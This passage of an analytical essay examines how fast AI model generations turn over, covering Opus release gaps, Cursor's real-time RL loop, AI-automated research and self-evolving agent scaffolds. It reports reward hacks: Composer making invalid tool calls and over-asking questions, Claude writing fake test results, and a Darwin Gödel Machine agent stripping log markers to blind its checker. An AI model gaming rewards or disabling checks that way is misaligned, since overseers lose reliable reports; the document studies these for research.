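Anthropic sells several lines of models at once, so even the average gap between its own releases mixes lineages. The Opus line alone gives a better estimate. The first two dates come from headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6* and the others from Anthropic.

| Version | Release | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
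| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 |

The eight releases span 488 days, so the seven intervals between them average about 70 days (L = 0.19 years), or roughly five generations a year. The line's intervals have shortened from an average of 82 days for the first four to 53 days for the last three, but 53 days is still more than six times the industry-wide gap of eight days.

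Five generations a year is an upper estimate for traits that pretraining fixes, because some versions may share a base and Anthropic does not identify them in its release notes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has knowledge up to May 2026, two months before its release, so Anthropic must have trained it on recent data. A new base would explain this, but so would further pretraining of an old one. Traits fixed in pretraining went through one new generation in sixteen months if Anthropic built a new base only at the change from 4 to 5, and seven if it built one for every version.

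A shared name also doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and may derive more from that model than from Opus 4.8.

Developers can also shorten the interval between models by splitting the same progress into smaller releases. Segreto attributes part of the recent speed-up to developers releasing small updates as they go instead of saving everything for a yearly flagship, and notes that they can make this switch only once. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster even when it isn't. To avoid this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) filled in values for the days between record-setting models as if progress had been steady. It still found acceleration on three of its four measures, so smaller, more frequent releases do not explain the whole change.

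How a laboratory packages its releases matters even more for selection. Suppose it trains three candidates each quarter, keeps the best, and releases that model's improvements in three monthly installments. The three releases involve only one round of selection, so they count as one generation in the breeder's equation.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor keeps updating its models' weights after release, whereas most developers leave them unchanged until the next version. Its first model to learn continually from users was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next one. Cursor's Composer is a coding agent, a model that carries out whole tasks with tools. Its loop is slower than Tab's, but it is the fastest that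 any developer has documented for a coding agent in commercial use.

Such training is easier to explain with the simpler Tab model. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25 percent. The model varies its behavior at random, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. If training fully succeeded, Tab would have one consistent threshold for when to interrupt a programmer, a small increase in coherence that requires no selection between models.

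Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the equivalent loop for Composer in March 2026. A cycle has five steps:

1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint while Cursor's software records how they respond. A cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. Its training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
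4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can deploy several checkpoints a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because training works best on behavior that the current version of the model produced. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps users.

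The tests in the fourth step include CursorBench, which Cursor's engineers built from their own coding sessions. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes tasks with short, ambiguous instructions and solutions that run to hundreds of lines across many files. These tasks make CursorBench more realistic than many public benchmarks. In this loop, Cursor uses it to catch bad updates, not to choose the best of several updates.

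Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. With Composer 1.5, the real-time training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent, lowered dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent and cut response delays by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles these improvements took, so the gain per cycle is unknown. Rush reports that Composer 2, which had a new round of pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning, scored 37 percent higher on CursorBench than Composer 1.5. The measures differ, but the larger redesign seems to have changed the model more than the real-time training did.

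#### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without producing the behavior the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call. A failed task received a negative reward, but a task with an invalid call received none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

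In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit them, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

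Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with reward hacking, because nobody complains when a model cheats in a simulated task. Cursor's later experience with Composer 2.5 supports the point about simulated tasks. The model had to rebuild a deleted feature in one such task, and it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. But the clarifying questions are a problem for the rest of the argument, because staff monitoring exposed them, and users' responses were already part of the reward that went wrong.

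### Continued training or selection?

Cursor is better described as continuing to train a single Composer model than as producing a new generation with every five-hour checkpoint, which would make about 1,750 generations a year. SemiAnalysis describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a loop in which a model generates responses, an environment scores them, and a trainer updates the weights and sends them back to the model. Composer's loop has the same parts, with programmers in place of the simulated environment. A normal training run repeats the loop many times before anyone chooses between models, and releasing each update to customers does not make it a new generation.

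The Price equation gives the same answer. There are no rivals to select between, as in Harris's chain of programs with one successor each, so all the change falls in the transmission term. The reward hacks also arose through changes within one model, without selection between rival checkpoints.

The regression tests add a little selection, because a rejected update leaves no descendants. If they block the worst 5 percent of updates and the updates' scores follow a bell curve, the selection intensity i is about 0.11, compared with 0.85 for picking the best of three. Five hours of training also produces only small differences for the tests to detect. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that deploys the updated model only if users accept more of its suggestions than the original's in an A/B test. That selection would be stronger,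 but it still compares a model only with its own earlier state.

Speeding up a loop like Composer's would therefore not have the effect the breeder's equation predicts for shorter generations. The rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch of data, so if Cursor doubled the number of daily updates without gaining users, each update would have half as much data. The loop may even get slower, because programmers now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often.

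By this count, Composer went through three steps between October 2025 and May 2026, from the original to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, regardless of how many checkpoints Cursor deployed in between. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 rather than from Composer 1.5's weights, so it did not inherit what Composer 1.5 had learned from users unless Cursor also trained it on the older model's output. The fixes to the reward could carry over because they were part of the training system.

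Cursor could turn its loop into real selection by running several versions at once. Jackson and colleagues are already exploring Composer models tailored to particular organizations or kinds of work, and these would be the variants. If Cursor compared them every month and started all the next versions from the winner, Composer would have twelve effective generations a year, each with well over a hundred rounds of training.

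## How far automated research could shorten the cycle

A new base model takes about a year, far longer than Composer's five-hour loop, because the developer trains it from scratch instead of adjusting existing weights. AI systems can shorten that year only where human labor takes the time. People spend part of the year writing code and interpreting results, and AI can now do much of this faster. They spend the rest waiting for computations and test results, and deciding what to do next.

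### Which stages AI labor speeds up

To make a new model, a developer chooses ideas, writes code, runs small experiments, carries out the main training run, evaluates the result and deploys it. Of these steps, AI has probably sped up coding the most. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged in May 2026. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

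Experiments take labor and computation, and AI can reduce both. At every model release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Gains on a frontier training run are probably much smaller, because engineers have already spent years making that code efficient.

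Claude can also come up with ideas when people have set the goal. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A laboratory that cheaply produces thousands of ideas from small experiments still has to find out which ones work at full scale.

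Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to try next. It took 129 research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor choices, the results are weak evidence about whether Claude generally has better judgment than researchers, but stronger evidence that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.5.

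AI labor can do much less to shorten the main training run, because the time goes to computation. It can prevent some delays. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken staff two or three days. But adding AI engineers will not shorten a run that needs three months of computing on the available chips.

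More labor also cannot remove some of the delays in evaluation and deployment. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. But it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Developers also have to wait a month to see how users treat a model over a month, and people still decide when to release it.

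### A worked example

Suppose a model generation takes 50 weeks, with 25 spent on labor that AI could speed up and 25 on computing, waiting and human decisions. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Weeks of labor | Weeks of other time | Total now | Total with labor ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Writing code | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Small experiments | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |
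| Main training run | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Deployment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole cycle | 25 | 25 | 50 | 27.5 |

Making labor ten times faster makes the whole cycle only 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous labor would leave a 25-week cycle, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If labor takes up a fraction p of the cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

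The main training run is the slowest stage that AI labor does not shorten. Even if every other stage took no time, the cycle would still last 12 weeks, which allows about four generations a year. To reach the fifty a year in the earlier examples, the developer would have to cut the run to a week or less, or build some generations without a new run.

Developers can overlap stages, for instance by writing code for the next model while the current one trains. With perfect overlap, the laboratory in the example could start a training run every 12 weeks without speeding up any stage. It would release four models a year, but each would still take 50 weeks from first idea to release. By the time the developer had evaluated one model, much of the design of the next few would be fixed, so the results could not influence it. Overlap therefore increases the number of models without proportionally increasing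 the number of rounds of selection. Training two models at once would not increase the rate of releases unless the developer bought more chips, because each run would get half the computing power.

### How much faster research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or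 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

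Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including details of bottlenecks. METR also published no figures for individual stages of training, which one would need to tell whether the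 generation interval is shrinking.

Epoch AI instead links the acceleration it found across the industry to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The shift to reasoning models probably explains little of METR's result, because Anthropic had released its first one by February 2025, well inside METR's comparison period.

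Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures automation by who does the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, messages and documents. One Claude examined how staff had done each kind of task, and another rated it on a scale from 0, with no AI involvement, to 5, with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

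By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, and fully autonomous on none. Claude rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The percentages also don't measure how much calendar time Claude saved. If it led only quick tasks, or tasks that staff used to do while a model was training, the next model would arrive no sooner.

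Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of early signs that it could soon.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the factor, in three steps, at about ten. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

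The first separates better methods from more computing power. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let a be the old growth rate of efficiency and c the growth rate of training compute, which has not sped up. For the total to double, efficiency must now grow k times as fast as before, where

k·a + c = 2(a + c), so k = 2 + c/a.

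If compute and methods contributed equally in the past, k is 3. If compute contributed half as much as methods, k is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labor from the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). With no extra compute, finding better methods k times as fast takes k² times as much labor, or 4 to 9 times as much.

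Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, more researchers and more compute made up for this. The number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, holding it would require about a tenfold increase in labor.

The second step is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If k is 3 and labor has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, which makes labor more important than compute, the required increase is 3^(1/0.7), or about 5 times. With an exponent of 0.3, it is about 39 times. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten, but notes that Anthropic's staff estimate a similar speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models.

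Researchers' own estimates of how much AI increases their output are weak evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and considered the results poor evidence of risk because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

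Cotra describes tenfold labor as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. In the worked example, tenfold labor shortens the cycle from 50 weeks to 27.5. But Cotra's model treats progress as continuous, with no generations, so its result would be the same whether Anthropic released one greatly improved model a year or twenty slightly improved ones.

### Larger steps or more generations

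Progress per year is the number of generations that year multiplied by the average improvement in each. A laboratory that gains 10 points a year from one new model can double its progress by making two such models a year, or by making one that gains 20 points. METR's figure would be the same in both cases.

Producing two models a year affects selection very differently from producing one with a larger improvement. In the earlier example of a correlated response, coherence rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per generation because it was weakly linked to coding ability. Two models a year would double the yearly rise. One model with a larger improvement would leave the yearly rise at about 0.06, unless the developer also chose among more candidates or more varied ones. The extra improvement would come from redesign, which belongs to the transmission term, and a larger redesign could raise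 or lower coherence by more than selection does.

There is good reason to expect larger steps for base models, because a full training run ties up a great many chips. A developer with twice as many good ideas has reason to put them all into the next run instead of paying for a second one. Anthropic's release dates are inconclusive. The average gap between its releases nearly halved from 2025 to 2026, which would be enough to explain METR's doubling without larger steps, but the gap between Opus releases fell by only about a third. Neither figure shows how often Anthropic chose among rival candidates.

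### Can training runs get shorter?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. It names two main obstacles to runaway progress: limited computing power for experiments, and training runs that could take months for each new generation. Better algorithms, it argues, ease both by reducing the computation a given experiment or run needs. It estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a training run that takes three months today would take six weeks half a year from now and about three weeks a year from now, on the same chips and for a model of the same quality.

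The last condition matters because developers want a better model, not the same one sooner. Forethought observes that AI companies use efficiency gains both to make existing capabilities cheaper and to train more capable systems at the same or higher cost. An efficiency gain can shorten the run only to the extent that the developer does not use it to train a more capable model. If AI researchers made efficiency double every two months, developers could have shorter runs and better models at once, but they would not necessarily choose to shorten the runs. The reason to do so is that new ideas would reach the next model earlier, an advantage that grows as ideas arrive faster.

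In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company avoids waiting for a long training run to finish by training its model continuously. In early 2027 it updates the model every day, training it further on data that the previous day's version produced. As with Composer's updates, the daily versions would count as 365 effective generations a year only if the company made several competing versions each day and built the next day's from the best. Mowshowitz thinks actual acceleration is several months ahead of this scenario.

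In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but thinks friction will grow with the number of agents and the amount of compute. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, which Lambert considers a very different skill. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other tasks. If Lambert is right, AI will shorten the early experiments much more than the final assembly of a model.

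Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* answers a similar objection, though not Lambert's in particular. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This is a fair reply to the worry about originality, but it doesn't show that agents can combine hundreds of changes into one reliable model. METR's doubling doesn't settle the matter either, since a single change from one straight line to a steeper one would fit Lambert's view.

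The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. These further improvements would together add 11 to 25 percent to the first before dying out.

Naam published this in September 2026 and gave the absence of visible acceleration as one of the reasons. METR's assessment, less than six weeks later, is evidence against that reason, and Mowshowitz's point about unreleased models explains why outsiders could have missed the change. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But Cotra's third step, in which AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the pace, resembles Naam's argument that progress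 keeps getting harder. A doubling so far is compatible with either forecast.

Model generations can get shorter without runaway progress. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, it could cut the labor in each cycle to almost nothing and leave the cycle permanently shorter. Whether developers will shorten the stages that don't consist of labor matters more for selection than whether progress runs away.

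### Decisions to wait

Anthropic recently lengthened one of those stages deliberately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. In the worked example, a six-week delay would lengthen the cycle from 50 weeks to 56.

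The effect on progress may be much smaller. If Anthropic's researchers keep running small experiments during the delay, the next model's training can start with better methods. That generation would then take longer but improve more, so yearly progress would barely change. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

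Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait matters more as the rest of the cycle shrinks. The Opus line's average interval is about 70 days, or 5.2 generations a year. If work on each new version had to stop until the wait was over, 14 extra days would reduce this to 4.3 generations a year, and 60 to 90 extra days to between 2.8 and 2.3. If everything else took no time, a 14-day wait would limit the line to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four.

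These limits apply only if each new model must help build the next. Anthropic can keep using its previous model during the wait, so the rule delays the newest model's contribution more than it delays the next training run.

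## Agents and scaffolds that evolve in hours or days

Developers can change a scaffold without waiting for a training run. Several research groups now let AI agents rewrite scaffolds, sometimes their own, and keep the versions that do best on tests. These experiments are the closest thing in AI development to a cattle breeder's program, because they have many candidates with known parents. Each generation lasts hours or days. But in most of these experiments every candidate runs on the same frozen model, which limits how much selection can affect coherence.

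### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their first agent was a short Python program around a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration has five steps:

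1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the rest, which were about half of all new agents.

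An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20 percent gets 0.047, so the system picks it about a tenth as often. Once the better agent has four children, its weight drops to 0.1. Good agents therefore have more descendants, but weak ones always keep some chance.

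An 80-iteration run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In another run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The evolved agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that another change added a history of what the agent had tried before and why it failed.

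Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

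The version without an archive resembles Harris's chain of programs, in which each has one successor. It did not choose among rivals and rejected only agents that could no longer edit code. It improved by 3 points on one benchmark and not at all on the other. In another version, the first agent wrote every change, and selection among the results still nearly doubled the SWE-bench score. Letting agents modify themselves added another 11 points, although the full run also cost more than twice as much as either of these versions.

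Always choosing the best agent as the parent produced worse results than sometimes choosing weaker ones. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a stricter selection rule would have excluded them. High selection intensity on the current score can therefore reduce the eventual gain.

A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tackles this problem much as dairy breeders did with progeny tests, by rating an agent on how well its descendants perform. Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents while using fewer CPU hours.

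### Iterations, generations and a gamed score

Two iterations ran at a time, so each new agent took about eight hours to write and test, and the 80 iterations could produce at most about 40 successive generations. Actual lines of descent could be much shorter, because any agent in the archive could be a parent, however old. For the same reason, the generation interval L, which depends on the age of parents, was longer than eight hours.

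Another run by Zhang and colleagues shows how short a line of agents can be and how an agent can game its score. In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result as plain text without running anything. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that would not do this. The system added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and a checking program counted a fabricated call whenever the model imitated those markers in its own text.

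After 150 iterations, agent 114 had the highest score, a perfect 2.0, though it was only two modifications away from the first agent. Against instructions, it had removed the markers from the log, so the checker had nothing to find even though Claude could still fabricate results. Agent 96 had made real progress, for example by deleting invented tool calls from the output, but scored only 1.67. Selection on this score would have favored the descendants of the agent that disabled the check. The agents could not see the checking program, and Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was more frequent when they could.

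Some agents change even faster. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. If it keeps only one version of itself, this is continued learning, as with Cursor's Composer, and not a new generation.

### AIDE²: seven generations in eight days

AIDE², developed at the company Weco AI, evolves research agents, which improve code by running experiments on it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to raise a program's score within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The new version replaces the current one only if it earns a higher grade on data that the research agent never sees.

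The hidden grade affected which rewrites were rejected. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible scores.

In eight days the outer loop produced 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Only accepted rewrites became parents, so the run had seven effective generations, averaging 27 hours and about 14 candidates each. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, so seven may be higher than is typical.

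AIDE² was less self-referential than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because Weco's product wrote every rewrite in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an evolved agent would write better ones. They ran the outer loop for 50 steps, three times with the evolved agent and three times with the product. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the product. Three runs are too few to detect a small difference, but there is no sign yet that these generations make later ones faster or larger.

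One accepted change affected the grading. A scoring script for one task failed every test case if any one of them crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But such a patch can raise an agent's grade without making it a better researcher, and selection on the grade would still favor it.

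### ASI-Evolve: 1,773 rounds but far fewer generations

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to search for model architectures, ways of cleaning training data and reinforcement learning algorithms, rather than scaffolds. In each round of the architecture search, the system gives a language model some of the best earlier designs, the lessons from testing them and relevant points from about 100 research papers. The language model writes a new design, and the system uses it to train a very small model, with about 20 million parameters, from scratch. The design's score combines the small model's training error, its benchmark results and an AI judge's rating of qualities such as simplicity and novelty.

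Over 1,773 rounds, the search found 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet, a human design, in larger models of about 340 million parameters. In a final test at 1.3 billion parameters, the best of them averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet across 14 benchmarks. Mamba2, another human design, averaged 0.34 points more than DeltaNet.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same search, since the benchmark results are identical. Several searches ran in parallel and drew parents from a shared pool of the 50 best designs. The pool stayed fixed for the first 200 experiments and then changed only once every 50, so a new design could not become a parent until the next update. This allows for about 32 generations, but real lines of descent were probably shorter, because 78 percent of the successful designs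 found after experiment 900 had parents from before that experiment.

The search took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per experiment. A batch of 50 experiments would take about six hours on 50 GPUs, and proportionally longer on fewer.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | ASI-Evolve (architectures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 80 | 99 | 1,773 |
| Effective generations | At most about 40 | 7 | At most about 32 |
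| Length of a generation | 8 hours or more | 27 hours on average | About 280 GPU-hours |
| Candidates per generation | 2 at a time | About 14 | 50 |
| What passes on | The agent's code | The agent's code, plus a record of earlier attempts | The design's code and written lessons, but no weights |
| What the score measures | Coding tasks solved | Hidden results on research tasks | Training error, benchmarks and an AI judge's opinion |

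### What evolving a scaffold can do to coherence

None of these studies reports a test of coherence. Their scores measure how well agents program or do research, not whether the agents' preferences are stable or transitive. Any effect on coherence has to be inferred from the kinds of changes the loops make.

A scaffold could help an agent follow Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps. A log can record the options the agent has rejected, a planning step can let it look ahead, and a final check can block any choice that breaks the policy. An agent with all three could stop losing money, even if its model alone would still accept the losing trades.

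Making choices more uniform can make them less coherent, though. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. If it answers each of the three questions once, its answers form a cycle 37 percent of the time. If a scaffold runs each question five times and takes the majority answer, each choice goes the usual way 84 percent of the time, but the answers form a cycle 59 percent of the time. By reducing random variation, the scaffold has made the agent easier to exploit. A scaffold that stored one ranking of A, B and C and always used it would remove the cycle.

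Selection will keep such devices only if they raise the score enough to justify their cost. Srikanth and colleagues report that the outer loop of AIDE² proposed majority votes and other ways of combining several answers, but never kept one. According to the agent's own analyses, the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search. The Darwin Gödel Machine did keep a device that makes several attempts and picks the best, and its better agents cost more to run than the first one.

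Selection for memory may not favor a complete record either. The first AIDE² agent put its whole history into each prompt when it wrote or improved a program. The final agent uses a short summary, with up to three recurring error messages if bugs are frequent, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave more money for search and prevent the crashes that occurred when the first agent's history outgrew the model's limit. But an agent that sees only a summary of recent events could forget an option it turned down earlier, and Thornley's policy requires it to remember those options.

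AIDE² did make behavior more uniform in one test. The task, improving a physics-based weather-forecasting program, was unlike anything in the selection tests. Each of two evolved agents found the same family of changes and almost the same gain in all three attempts, while the results of the first agent and of Weco's product varied widely. This is evidence that the evolved agents search more reliably when given a goal. Coherence also concerns how an agent ranks different goals, which the test did not involve.

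Reward hacking became less common in the same lineage although nobody had selected for that, which may be an example of a correlated response. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of GPU code, and counted a case as reward hacking if the code was faster in an isolated test but crashed or lost more than half of the speed-up in real use. The rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for the last, or from about 21 to 12 of 38 cases. One possible reason is that the hidden grade had already penalized solutions that did well only on visible scores. Another is that a reminder of the hidden scoring was added to the model's instructions along the way. Coherence could also change considerably in seven generations if it were tied this closely to the grade.

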